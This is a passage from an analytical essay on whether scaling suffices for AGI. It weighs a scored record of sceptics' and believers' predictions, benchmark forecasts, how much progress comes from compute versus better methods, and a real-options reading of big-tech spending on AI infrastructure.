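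Gary Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". This claim can't be scored because it says "may" and gives no date, but anyone who read it as a forecast of a plateau would have been surprised by GPT-4 a year later. In December 2022 Marcus predicted more specifically that GPT-4, then unreleased, would still make foolish errors and invent facts. OpenAI confirmed both in its report on the model.

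Two other sceptical predictions concerned reasoning. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a test of competition mathematics, in 2021, they wrote that more progress would "likely need new algorithmic advancements". Within roughly a year, the best score rose from about 5 percent to 50 percent, after Google gave a very large language model, Minerva, further training on mathematical text. Part of that gain came from using more computation to answer each problem. Minerva solved about 34 percent of the problems with one attempt each, and 50 percent when it produced many answers and chose the most common. A 2021 essay on the forum LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that such models would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning and that "little will come of it". In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the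 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The economist Bryan Caplan thought that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. After ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, he bet Matthew Barnett in January 2023 that no AI would get A's on five of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Caplan had won his previous 24 bets, as Barnett notes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. About three months after the bet, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan first suspected that his blog post had entered the training data, but he ruled this out when GPT-4 also got an A on a fresh exam (Caplan 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). The bet's deadline has not passed, but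 he is very likely to lose.

Believers have also made wrong predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. In 2022 Nautilus reported that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. In March 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. He was wrong if Altman is right that language models still "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that require judgment. Jaime Sevilla says some lab employees were also too optimistic about when AI could write a PhD thesis.

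Altman did better in March 2021, when he wrote that computer programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years. Well before that deadline, chatbots were doing both jobs, though people may dispute whether they think.

Unusually, Gwern published a list of forecasts and later marked them himself. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he looked two years ahead from May 2022 and correctly expected video to be the next kind of content that AI would learn to generate. He also expected the large technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models, which he now calls his most important wrong prediction. ChatGPT appeared six months later, and the companies rushed to compete with it. His marking is sometimes generous. He had predicted that models would pick up continual learning, the ability to keep learning after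 their initial training, "naturally" from ongoing training. He later noted that research strongly supports this but that nobody uses it in practice yet, so the prediction counts as a miss under the stricter rule.

| Side | Who and when | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Progress on MATH will probably need new algorithms | Wrong by June 2022, though repeated sampling helped |
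| Sceptic | *larger language models may disappoint you*, 2021 | Little will come of models' abstract reasoning | Wrong by July 2025 |
| Sceptic | LeCun, January 2022 | No text-trained model will learn that objects move with a table | Wrong by March 2023 |
| Sceptic | Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning may be reaching scaling limits | Too vague to score |
| Sceptic | Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4 will make foolish errors and invent facts | Right, March 2023 |
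| Sceptic | Caplan, January 2023 | No AI will get A's on five of six exams by January 2029 | Open, probably wrong |
| Believer | Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will outdo radiologists within five years | Wrong, 2021 |
| Believer | Altman, March 2021 | AI will read legal documents and give medical advice within five years | Right |
| Believer | Gwern, May 2022 | Large companies will not give users direct access to their models | Wrong within a year |
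| Believer | Gwern, May 2022 | Video generation comes next | Right, February 2024 |
| Believer | Musk, March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Wrong |
| Believer | Altman, February 2026 | Students then in their second year will graduate into a world with AGI | Open until 2028 |

Each side has three clear misses, so the record is less one-sided than Altman or Aschenbrenner suggests. The sceptics' misses all underestimated what models could do with language or mathematics. Hinton and Musk overestimated how soon AI would match people across a whole profession or at everything. On this small sample, believers have judged the capability claim better than sceptics, but have announced something close to the sufficiency claim too early. A different twelve predictions could produce a different score, and sceptics who predict that something will never happen have few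 chances to be proved right.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Organised forecasts are harder to cherry-pick, because many people answer the same question before anyone knows the result. These forecasts have consistently underestimated AI progress. In August 2021, professional forecasters expected the best AI score on the MATH benchmark to reach 12.7 percent by June 2022, but it reached 50 percent. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, experts on average gave a 21 percent chance, and superforecasters a 9 percent chance, to a MATH score as high as the one AI had achieved by mid-2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on two tests of knowledge and reading.

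The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, repeated the exercise in late 2025 with the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI model to score 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

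The LiveCodeBench result is weaker evidence than it seems. The problems change over time, so later models may score lower on newer sets, although the institute will count at least 33 percent as the outcome. A reader also pointed out in a comment on the article that the hard set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, while GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14 percent would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20, and the best of several such models would do so more often. So this result alone can't show that the experts were years behind. The institute's conclusion is more convincing because the earlier misses were in the same direction.

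The experts' errors do not show that people in labs forecast better, because nobody has published a comparable set of dated forecasts from a representative group of lab employees. The experts expected too little, so a more optimistic forecaster could have been more accurate, but one who expected far too much could have been just as inaccurate.

The fastest gains have come on tests designed to be hard for AI. In ARC-AGI, the test-taker infers the rule behind a few coloured-grid puzzles and applies it to a new one. The researcher François Chollet created it in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems unlike those it has seen. FrontierMath consists of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to remain hard for AI for at least several years.

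| Test | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0 percent (GPT-3, 2020) | 5 percent (GPT-4o, 2024); 76 percent (o3 preview, December 2024); 98 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | About 5 percent (July 2025) | 97.6 percent (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5 percent (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 30 percent (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 63 percent (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

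The last ARC-AGI-3 score is from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) and used the standard setup, which the ARC Prize Foundation treats as its like-for-like measure. On the same day, the model scored 37 points higher, at 99.9 percent, with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A result can therefore depend heavily on the software around the model. On FrontierMath, the first and last scores come from slightly different sets of problems. Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors that affected 42 percent of the problems. The corrections cannot account for much of the rise, because the 2025 models could still have scored 58 percent even if the errors had made them fail every affected problem.

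Test makers also choose problems that current models fail, so scores on new tests start near zero and later gains look steep. But sceptics had often predicted that language models would get stuck on unfamiliar problems, and those models now solve most of the puzzles in the first ARC test and in its interactive successor, so sceptics who relied on low scores from 2024 need new evidence.

### How much of the progress came from scaling

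The ARC-AGI scores support broad scaling much more than naive scaling. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 as OpenAI's largest pretrained model to date, scored only about 10 percent on the first version of the test. The o3 preview had reached 76 percent two months earlier through reinforcement learning and long reasoning at the time of use. Sceptics were close to right if they said that larger pretraining runs would not solve ARC, but wrong if they said that language models would not solve it.

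Naive scaling had its clearest success with GPT-3, which used nearly the same design as GPT-2 but had about 117 times as many parameters. Unlike GPT-2, it could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Few later models allow such a clean comparison, because developers changed the method, the data and the compute together.

Researchers try to separate these causes by estimating effective compute, the amount of compute an older method would have needed to reach the same result. Suppose that in one year a lab uses four times as much compute and improves its methods so that each unit does the work of 2.8 old ones. Effective compute then grows about elevenfold, or about 3.5 doublings. Two of those doublings come from the added compute, so by this measure scaling accounts for 57 percent of the growth and better methods account for the rest.

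The rate of 2.8 is close to the best estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. In a separate calculation, the paper attributed 60 to 95 percent of the performance gains to more compute and data, and the rest to algorithms. Aschenbrenner offers his trendlines as a reason to trust scaling, but they give about equal weight to computing power and better algorithms, and add further gains from removing limits on how people use models. Even the believers' record therefore reflects research as well as scaling.

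Such divisions assume that better methods help models of every size equally, which appears to be false. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced innovations in small models and found much smaller gains than the roughly 22,000-fold improvement that earlier work implied for 2012 to 2023. They could account for an almost 7,000-fold gain at the frontier, but most of it came from two changes whose advantage grows with compute. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was DeepMind's better balance between model size and training data.

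When a new method works best at large scale, the share of the gain credited to compute depends on which change is counted first. Suppose a new method doubles effective compute in a small model but multiplies it by 20 in a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. Together, the two changes give a 20,000-fold gain. If we count the extra compute first, it accounts for a factor of 1,000, or about 70 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If we count the method first, compute accounts for a factor of 10,000, or about 93 percent. Both figures are correct, so believers can fairly say that the method would have achieved little without scale, even though sceptics are also right that scale would have achieved less on its own.

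Sara Hooker, who used to lead a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training compute and performance has become unpredictable. She points out that smaller models keep overtaking much larger ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for instance, outperformed Falcon 180B, which was released the year before. Her start-up is betting on systems that adapt efficiently, so she has a stake in the argument, as the labs do.

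Her examples are better evidence against adding parameters than against adding compute. The small Llama was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Llama had about a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but, at six operations per parameter per token, used about a fifth of its compute. It also used more than twice as much compute as GPT-3, which it easily beats. Some small models owe their quality more directly to large ones. Google, for example, trained the smaller versions of Gemma 2 to imitate a bigger model. Even so, better data and training methods let Llama beat Falcon with a fifth of the compute, which is a substantial gain. Gwern expected part of this, predicting after DeepMind's correction that parameter counts would stop growing and that developers would train models of about the same size more thoroughly.

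Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-5 challenges naive scaling more directly. OpenAI does not disclose its training compute, but Epoch estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less than GPT-4.5, although it was the better model. On Epoch's account, OpenAI gained more by using extra compute for reinforcement learning than for another huge pretraining run, and lacked the time to apply the new training at full scale to a larger model. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, which would make GPT-5 only a pause in naive scaling.

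Longer reasoning at the time of use makes it even harder to divide the credit. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that reasoning models have improved mainly because they produce longer chains of reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive. A defender of training can reply that reinforcement learning taught the models to use those longer chains well, and that a weak pretrained model would have benefited less. Whatever the exact shares, the record since 2024 supports broad scaling combined with new methods much better than it supports naive scaling.

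### What past failures imply about the next sceptic

If sceptics have often been wrong, we should trust the next one somewhat less, but how much less depends on how we learned about the failures. A failed prediction makes a good story because someone can show the machine doing what was supposed to be impossible, while a prediction that still holds gets little attention. If sceptics made 100 predictions about what AI could not do and 60 failed, people who remembered 54 of the failures but only four of the 40 that held would think sceptics were wrong 93 percent of the time. Academics may have the opposite problem, because they remember the unfulfilled promises. In the late 1950s, according to Transformer, The New York Times described an early neural network as the embryo of a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

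The sceptics' failed predictions also have to concern the same kind of claim as the one in dispute. Most were about particular tasks, and their failure makes it more likely that scaling will succeed at the next task too. But scaling is sufficient for AGI only if it overcomes every obstacle. If AGI depended on 20 independent abilities, and each had a 95 percent chance of coming from scaling, the chance of getting all 20 would be only 36 percent. Defenders of scaling can answer that the abilities are probably not independent, since progress on one tends to accompany progress on others. The chance would then be higher than 36 percent, but a good record on individual tasks still wouldn't rule out one lasting obstacle.

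A trend can also end after many sceptics have wrongly predicted its end. Nautilus compared scaling laws to Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip, which held for decades before arguably slowing down. A sceptic who predicted its end every year would have been wrong for decades. Those errors would have shown that the sceptic couldn't predict when the trend would end, but it could still end. Sceptics also make different claims at different times. If someone said in 2020 that larger networks could not learn arithmetic, that mistake is only weak evidence against the claim that companies will now run short of chips, electricity or money.

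People on both sides also revise their claims, which makes the record hard to keep. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus described his 2022 essay as being about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, a claim that no existing model can refute. That is a fair summary of part of the essay, which argued that predicting words is not the same as genuine comprehension. But the essay also suggested that diminishing returns might already be close, and later models made that suggestion look premature.

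Altman has shifted too. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. About 14 months later, he said he would bet that there was another architecture to find, as large an improvement as the transformer had been over earlier networks. Marcus calls this a significant retreat in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. The headline overstates Altman's remark, because he could expect a better architecture without thinking AGI depends on it. If OpenAI reaches AGI with a new architecture, believers could still count it as a success for scaling, and Marcus could say he had asked for new architectures all along.

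### Why the record leaves many outsiders unconvinced

Two people can read the same record correctly and still disagree if they began with different expectations. Suppose a lab researcher initially put the chance that scaling would be sufficient for AGI at 50 percent, and an academic put it at 10 percent. Both judge that the successes since 2020 were four times as likely if scaling is sufficient as if it isn't. The lab researcher should now be at 80 percent and the academic at about 31 percent, so the gap between them has grown from 40 points to 49. In this case the track record strengthens the lab researcher's optimism but does not explain why she was more optimistic to begin with, which selection could explain.

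Sceptics and believers may also disagree about how strong the evidence is, because both can cite new methods such as reasoning systems as support for their view. An academic who attributes the progress since 2024 to these methods can accept every benchmark score and hardly change her view of naive scaling.

Surveys offer a rough check on whether people who know the public record find it persuasive. Support for the sufficiency claim was low in both the 2022 survey of language researchers and the AAAI survey published in 2025, even though ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models appeared between them. The two surveys differ too much to rule out a shift, but if the record alone were enough to convince informed people, the change would probably be more visible.

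Benchmarks may be part of the reason, because companies know which tests will attract attention and can prepare their models for them. An outsider may therefore reasonably discount a high score. Caplan had no stake in a lab and thought the excitement about AI was mostly hype, but he took GPT-4's result seriously within weeks, after checking it with an exam he had written himself and the model could not have seen.

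## What spending shows and when scaling is a cheap option

Many outside researchers know the forecasting record and still doubt that scaling is sufficient. Four of the largest technology companies know it too, and they plan to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in chips and data centres for AI. This spending does not prove that their managers are confident in scaling, because a company can sensibly pay for a project it expects to fail if the project is cheap to try and easy to drop. How far this explains the spending depends on whether scaling meets those two conditions.

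### How a real option works

A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share later at a fixed price. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this idea to investments such as factories, mines and research projects. A firm has a real option when it can pay a little now for the right to invest more later, once it knows whether the larger investment is worthwhile.

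Suppose a trial costs 10 and reveals whether scaling still works, and the firm puts the chance of that at 0.2. If scaling works, the firm can spend another 100 on data centres and earn 300. If it doesn't, the firm stops. On average, this plan is worth:

−10 + 0.2 × (300 − 100) = 30

A firm that committed all 110 at the start would face the same odds and the same prize, but its plan would be worth:

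0.2 × 300 − 110 = −50

The difference is 80 because the first firm keeps its 100 in the 80 percent of cases where the trial fails. This makes the trial worth paying for even though the firm thinks failure is four times as likely as success. But the trial has to be cheap. If it costs 50 instead of 10, the plan is worth −10, and the firm needs a 25 percent chance of success to break even instead of 5 percent.

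Dixit and Pindyck mostly use options to explain why firms delay. When a firm can't recover its money and expects to know more later, investing now means giving up the chance to learn first, so the expected return has to exceed the cost by a wide margin. But if the firm can learn only by spending, it has more reason to invest now. AI companies are partly in this position, because nobody can be sure how a model ten times larger will perform until someone trains it. However, a company could learn from a rival's model instead of training its own, and it can learn next year's chip and electricity prices by waiting.

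The trial also has to distinguish success from failure reliably. If half of the failures looked like successes in the trial, the firm would build its data centres in 60 percent of cases and earn the 300 in only 20 percent. The plan would then be worth −10, even with the cheap trial. Extrapolations from scaling curves are most reliable over short distances, so a successful training run is good evidence about the next model but weak evidence about AGI. The trial is therefore more informative for a firm that wants a better coding assistant than for one that wants AGI.

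### What companies spend and how their leaders defend it

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of it at Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. All four now plan to spend more in 2026 than he listed in January. The table gives their plans in billions of dollars.

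| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | At least 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Total | At least 630 | 720–740 |

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion, unless the industry slows down. Bank of America's estimate for the large cloud companies goes up to $1.163 trillion, about $163 billion more than the cash their businesses would bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) ("Big tech: record profits, but Wall Street trembles").

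Executives often defend this spending by arguing that investing too little or too late is riskier than investing too much. In July 2024, when an analyst asked whether Alphabet might build too much, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing", as Fierce Network reported. Mark Zuckerberg said on the Access podcast in September 2025 that it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that he saw more risk in being too slow. In October 2026, Amazon's Andy Jassy called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but the opportunity would not last that long.

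Pichai and Zuckerberg come close to stating the option explanation when they admit they may be overspending but argue that the alternative is worse. Neither argument requires scaling to produce AGI or shows that it probably will. Fitzgerald also counts how often each company mentions superintelligence in its quarterly reporting, and his October count was zero for both Amazon and Alphabet.

Whether underinvesting is the greater risk, as Pichai claims, depends on what the firm is buying. In the worked example, his claim would hold for the cheap trial, because a firm that skips it gives up an expected gain of 30, but not for committing everything at once, which has an expected loss of 50.

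### How large the stake is against cash flow

When Pichai made his remark, Alphabet had just spent $13.2 billion on capital investment in one quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $51.4 billion, while its operations brought in $42.3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Capital spending was about 120 percent of operating cash flow, up from about 50 percent a year earlier. A $5.2 billion payment for a European fine reduced that cash flow, but capital spending would have exceeded it even without the fine.

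In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported negative free cash flow (operating cash minus capital spending) for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Amazon and Meta also had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the previous 12 months was $62 billion, down 70 percent from a year earlier.

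Alphabet can still afford this spending. It ended the quarter with $265 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover shortfalls of $9.1 billion a quarter for about seven years. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that analysts expect Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative only until the quarter ending in September 2027. The company could once cover the spending easily from its income and now needs savings or outside money, but the spending doesn't threaten its survival.

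Capital spending also overstates what Alphabet pays to find out whether scaling works, because much of it builds capacity for paying customers. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion. A closer measure is the quarterly operating loss of $7.66 billion in Alphabet's central activities, which came mainly from AI research and development and equalled about 6 percent of the company's revenue. By that measure, testing whether scaling works is still fairly cheap for Alphabet. But the option is valuable only if the company can hold back the larger investment until it knows the result, and Alphabet is building the data centres while the test is running.

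Frontier labs are much less able to absorb losses. Anthropic's commitments for the next year exceed its annualized third-quarter revenue, so if its models stopped improving, the company might not survive. But its shareholders can lose only what they invested, so a fund that puts 1 percent of its money in Anthropic has a cheap option on AGI even if Anthropic is risking its survival.

### Whether companies can still stop

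*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments. These cover chips, servers and electricity, but also video rights, so not all of the money is for AI. Alphabet has committed another $130.5 billion to data centre and energy leases that have not yet started. In July, Fortune (2026) put the company's purchase commitments and other obligations at more than $800 billion. The purchase commitments alone now equal about four and a half years of capital spending at the 2026 rate.

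Suppose the firm in the worked example has to commit part of the 100 before the trial ends, and can't recover that part if scaling fails. Committing 37.5 reduces the option's value to zero, and committing 50 makes the plan lose 10 on average. Nobody outside Alphabet knows what share of its commitments it could cancel, resell or use for something else, so we can't work out how it compares with these figures.

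Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of payments for other companies' data centres and power equipment. If the tenants of those buildings can't pay, Alphabet will have to. This is the reverse of holding an option, because other firms have the right to Alphabet's money. Alphabet would probably have to pay when AI companies were already doing badly.

Customers have also signed contracts with Alphabet, whose backlog of promised revenue is $567.7 billion, equal to about 61 percent of the purchase commitments. The backlog gives Alphabet only limited protection because the customers' ability to pay depends on scaling. Anthropic, which Google partly owns, has agreed to buy $111 billion of computing from Google, equal to about a fifth of the backlog. If scaling disappointed, Alphabet could lose promised revenue from its AI customers just when it had more capacity than it needed.

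Some contracts do let companies leave. Meta owns 20 percent of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which Fitzgerald says should cost $41 billion, and will rent the Louisiana site from 2029 and the Texas site from 2028. When Meta announced the Louisiana deal in October 2025, it described a first lease of four years with options to extend. That is shorter than the seven-year average for data centres that Burch (2025) reports in *Economics of the AI Build-Out*. Leaving could still be expensive, because Meta guaranteed part of the site's value and may have to compensate the other owners if it leaves and the site has become less valuable.

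How companies raise money matters too, because they have to repay loans whether or not scaling works but don't have to repay shareholders. In the third quarter Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and raised $12.4 billion from new shares. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares and that Meta is considering $95 billion. Issuing shares would spread the possible losses over more people and leave the companies freer to stop scaling than borrowing the same amount would.

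No company has yet shown that it would stop spending on scaling. Microsoft's planned spending fell by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

### What the chips are worth if scaling fails

Pichai also said that if Alphabet built too much, the infrastructure would last a long time and the company could use it elsewhere. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that Meta could use spare computing capacity in its core business and, at worst, would build more slowly until it needed all the capacity it already had.

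Being able to recover money after a failure can make up for not being able to stop partway. If the firm in the worked example commits all 110 at once but can recover 62.5 when scaling fails, it breaks even at the same 20 percent chance of success. Recovering that 57 percent may be realistic for land, buildings and power connections, but it is harder for chips. About 65 percent of Alphabet's recent investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally assigns a useful life of six years. The rest went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years.

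In an August 2025 analysis on the website of Contrary, an investment firm, Burch claims that many AI chips last less than three years, but she gives little evidence. If she were right, the equipment that Alphabet bought in the third quarter for about $33 billion would lose roughly $11 billion of its value each year instead of $5.5 billion. Alphabet could then recover little if scaling failed several years after the purchase.

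The fallback also depends on how scaling fails. If models stopped improving but people kept using the existing ones, companies would still earn money from running those models on their chips. Meta describes its Muse assistant as very compute-intensive to run, so Muse could use spare capacity immediately. But Meta also expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and it would then need less computing than it does now unless use grew about tenfold.

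If demand for AI collapsed, every cloud company would have spare chips to rent out at the same time. Dixit and Pindyck give the example of a steel plant, which is hard to sell in a slump because other steelmakers don't need it either. Even healthy demand doesn't guarantee a good return. Alphabet has admitted that it earns less from AI Mode searches than from ordinary ones, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). The chips that answer those searches may be in constant use without replacing the advertising income that Google loses.

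### What a company loses by waiting

A firm could save the cost of the trial by watching a rival run it. If it could still earn the full 300 afterwards, waiting would be worth 0.2 × (300 − 100) = 40, more than the 30 it would expect from running its own trial. The firm should go first only if going second would cut its return by more than 50, or one sixth.

Firms can copy a competitor's AI model within months, but they also need somewhere to run it. Burch reported in August 2025 that customers had already leased 75 to 85 percent of the new data centre capacity due through 2029. A firm that waited for proof that scaling works might have to wait years longer for buildings and electricity, which could easily cost it a sixth of the return.

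Doing nothing can be even worse for a company with an existing business to protect. Suppose that if scaling works and the firm has not invested, a rival will take 100 of its current profits. Staying out then costs the firm 20 on average, so even the expensive trial, with an expected loss of 10, is the better choice. Google may be in this position, because chatbots compete with its search engine. A Reuters report carried by The Business Times described investors as worried both that the companies will overspend and that they will spend too little and fall behind rivals.

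Competition also makes the prize smaller. If two firms each pay for a trial and a data centre and then split the 300, each firm's plan is worth −10 + 0.2 × (150 − 100) = 0. Each can still have a good reason to keep up with the other, even though neither expects to gain. Heavy spending by all four companies is therefore weaker evidence of optimism than the same spending by one company with no competitors.

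### Why scaling is easy to manage

Scaling turns money into progress without requiring a new idea. A board that approves $10 billion for chips knows roughly what it will receive and when, and engineers can estimate the resulting model's loss in advance. If the board spent the same sum looking for a successor to the transformer, it might get nothing for ten years. Hiring more researchers doesn't guarantee that one of them will have the right idea. Scaling can therefore be easier to approve even when a manager suspects that a new idea would be worth far more.

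Investing in scaling is also safer for a manager's reputation. John Maynard Keynes observed in 1936 that failing conventionally is better for a person's reputation than succeeding unconventionally. If scaling fails, the head of a cloud company can point out that every competitor made the same bet, which a manager who had funded an obscure alternative could not do.

The computing power would also be useful if someone found a new idea. In an essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that a researcher may one day discover a learning method that gains much more from scale than today's methods do, and then run it in the industry's data centres. A company that agrees with Demis Hassabis that AI may need one or two more breakthroughs therefore has a reason to buy chips before they arrive. Its spending would be an option on other people's research as well as on naive scaling, which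 makes it even harder to infer from the spending what the company expects from naive scaling.

### Why each renewal costs more

If a trial succeeds, the firm gets a better model and the chance to buy a larger trial, but not AGI. Ord calculates that training compute grew about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and about 70-fold again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He remarks that in any other field we would certainly expect 70 times the resources to bring a noticeable improvement, and would take the need for such increases as a sign that things were going badly.

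Suppose a training run costs $100 million, each later run needs 70 times as much compute as the one before, and the price of computing halves between runs. The second run would cost $3.5 billion, the third about $120 billion, and the fourth more than $4 trillion, which no company could afford. A company for which scaling is a cheap option today may therefore be able to pay for only one or two more such increases.

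Ord also explains why the early believers could have been right to invest. Scaling was inefficient, but the largest training runs were still so small that a rich company could afford to make them thousands of times larger. The result might be a system that could replace more than half of human labour. If the return grows as fast as the cost, the chance of success that a firm needs to break even stays the same. Multiplying every amount in the worked example by 35 raises the cost of the trial to 350 and the final return to 10,500, but the break-even chance is still 5 percent.

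A lab does not have to pay for every new model out of savings. Small technical gains can bring large commercial gains, and profits from one model can help pay for the next. Ord thinks such returns could explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. He adds that a lab might need to pay for scaling only until its models could find better methods themselves.

Waiting would also make the renewals cheaper. If algorithms improve about threefold a year, the rate Ord uses, a step that takes 70 times as much compute today would take only about 2.6 times as much in three years. A lab with no competitors might well choose to wait. Companies that pay full price now are paying mostly for speed, so their spending may reflect their fear of arriving late more than their confidence that they will succeed.

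### What the spending implies about belief

Sarma and colleagues treat corporate investment as an implicit forecast of AI progress. Based on plans for 2025, they estimate that the big technology companies spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. By comparison, Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade. Companies risking this much of their own money have more reason to be careful than people who only make predictions.

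But Sarma and colleagues explain why the forecast is hard to interpret. The companies that invest the most often make the boldest predictions, so their investments and predictions reinforce each other and aren't independent evidence. The money is also concentrated in a few very large firms that have few comparably attractive places to invest it. A company with $200 billion to invest may choose AI simply because nothing else could absorb so much.

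The worked example shows how much the terms of the investment matter. The last column below gives the lowest chance of success at which each plan makes sense.

| What the firm does | Average result at a 20 percent chance | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 10 for a trial and can stop | +30 | 5 percent |
| Pays 10 for a trial, then shares the return with a rival | 0 | 20 percent |
| Pays 10 for a trial but has already promised half of the next 100 | −10 | 24 percent |
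| Commits all 110 and recovers 50 after a failure | −10 | 24 percent |
| Pays 50 for a trial and can stop | −10 | 25 percent |
| Commits all 110 and recovers nothing | −50 | 37 percent |

A firm that buys the cheap trial shows only that it puts the chance of success above 5 percent, while a firm that commits everything shows that it puts the chance above 37 percent. As companies sign longer contracts and borrow more, the option explanation therefore gets weaker and their spending becomes better evidence of what they believe. They may believe only that customers will keep buying computing power, since a data centre can pay for itself without AGI.

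Some economic models imply that even current spending is far too low. In March 2025 Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI released GATE, a model that combines a forecast of AI capability with a model of the wider economy. In GATE, investment buys compute, more compute automates more tasks, and the extra output can pay for still more compute. The model then calculates the level of investment that would benefit people most over time. With its default settings, that level was around $25 trillion for 2025, roughly 80 times the companies' spending at the time.

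This result depends on assumptions that sceptics reject. Under GATE's default settings, enough compute and better algorithms will eventually automate all work. That is close to the sufficiency claim for broad scaling, so the result can't serve as evidence for it. The model also counts benefits to society as a whole, while a company earns only what it can charge for.

Anthropic's prospectus implies $40 trillion of value a year. A 2 percent chance of producing that much for a single year would be worth $800 billion, more than the four companies plan to spend in 2026. If they could keep only a tenth of the value, they would need a 20 percent chance to justify the same sum. They may keep even less, since rivals are a few months behind and prices are falling. But if a company expects to keep most of the value, even very low odds would justify its spending, and we could then infer almost nothing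 from that spending about how likely the company thinks success is.

The option explanation fits the cloud companies better than the labs, though it fits them less well now than in 2024. Pichai was then able to present AI as a bet that Alphabet could easily afford to lose. Alphabet now spends more than its operations bring in and has promised to spend far more in later years. To justify that spending, a manager who still thought failure four times as likely as success would have to rely heavily on resale, other uses for the chips, or the harm of letting a rival win.

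Even if scaling were a perfect option, that would explain only why a company spends on it, and would give its leaders no reason to expect success. Sarma and colleagues report that Dario Amodei predicted in January 2026 that models would perform like Nobel laureates across several fields within one or two years. If he had meant only that the chance was worth paying for, he could have said so, as Pichai and Zuckerberg did. If he believes his forecast, his confidence must have another source, such as the track record, Anthropic's unpublished results, or the influence of his own stake.

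## What people who changed sides show

When a researcher leaves a frontier lab, her salary and new share grants stop immediately, but her knowledge of its unpublished results stays current for perhaps a year. Her statements in the first few months are therefore a partial test of why people like Amodei are confident about scaling. If researchers who leave stay as optimistic as before, their stake in the lab was probably not the main reason for their confidence.

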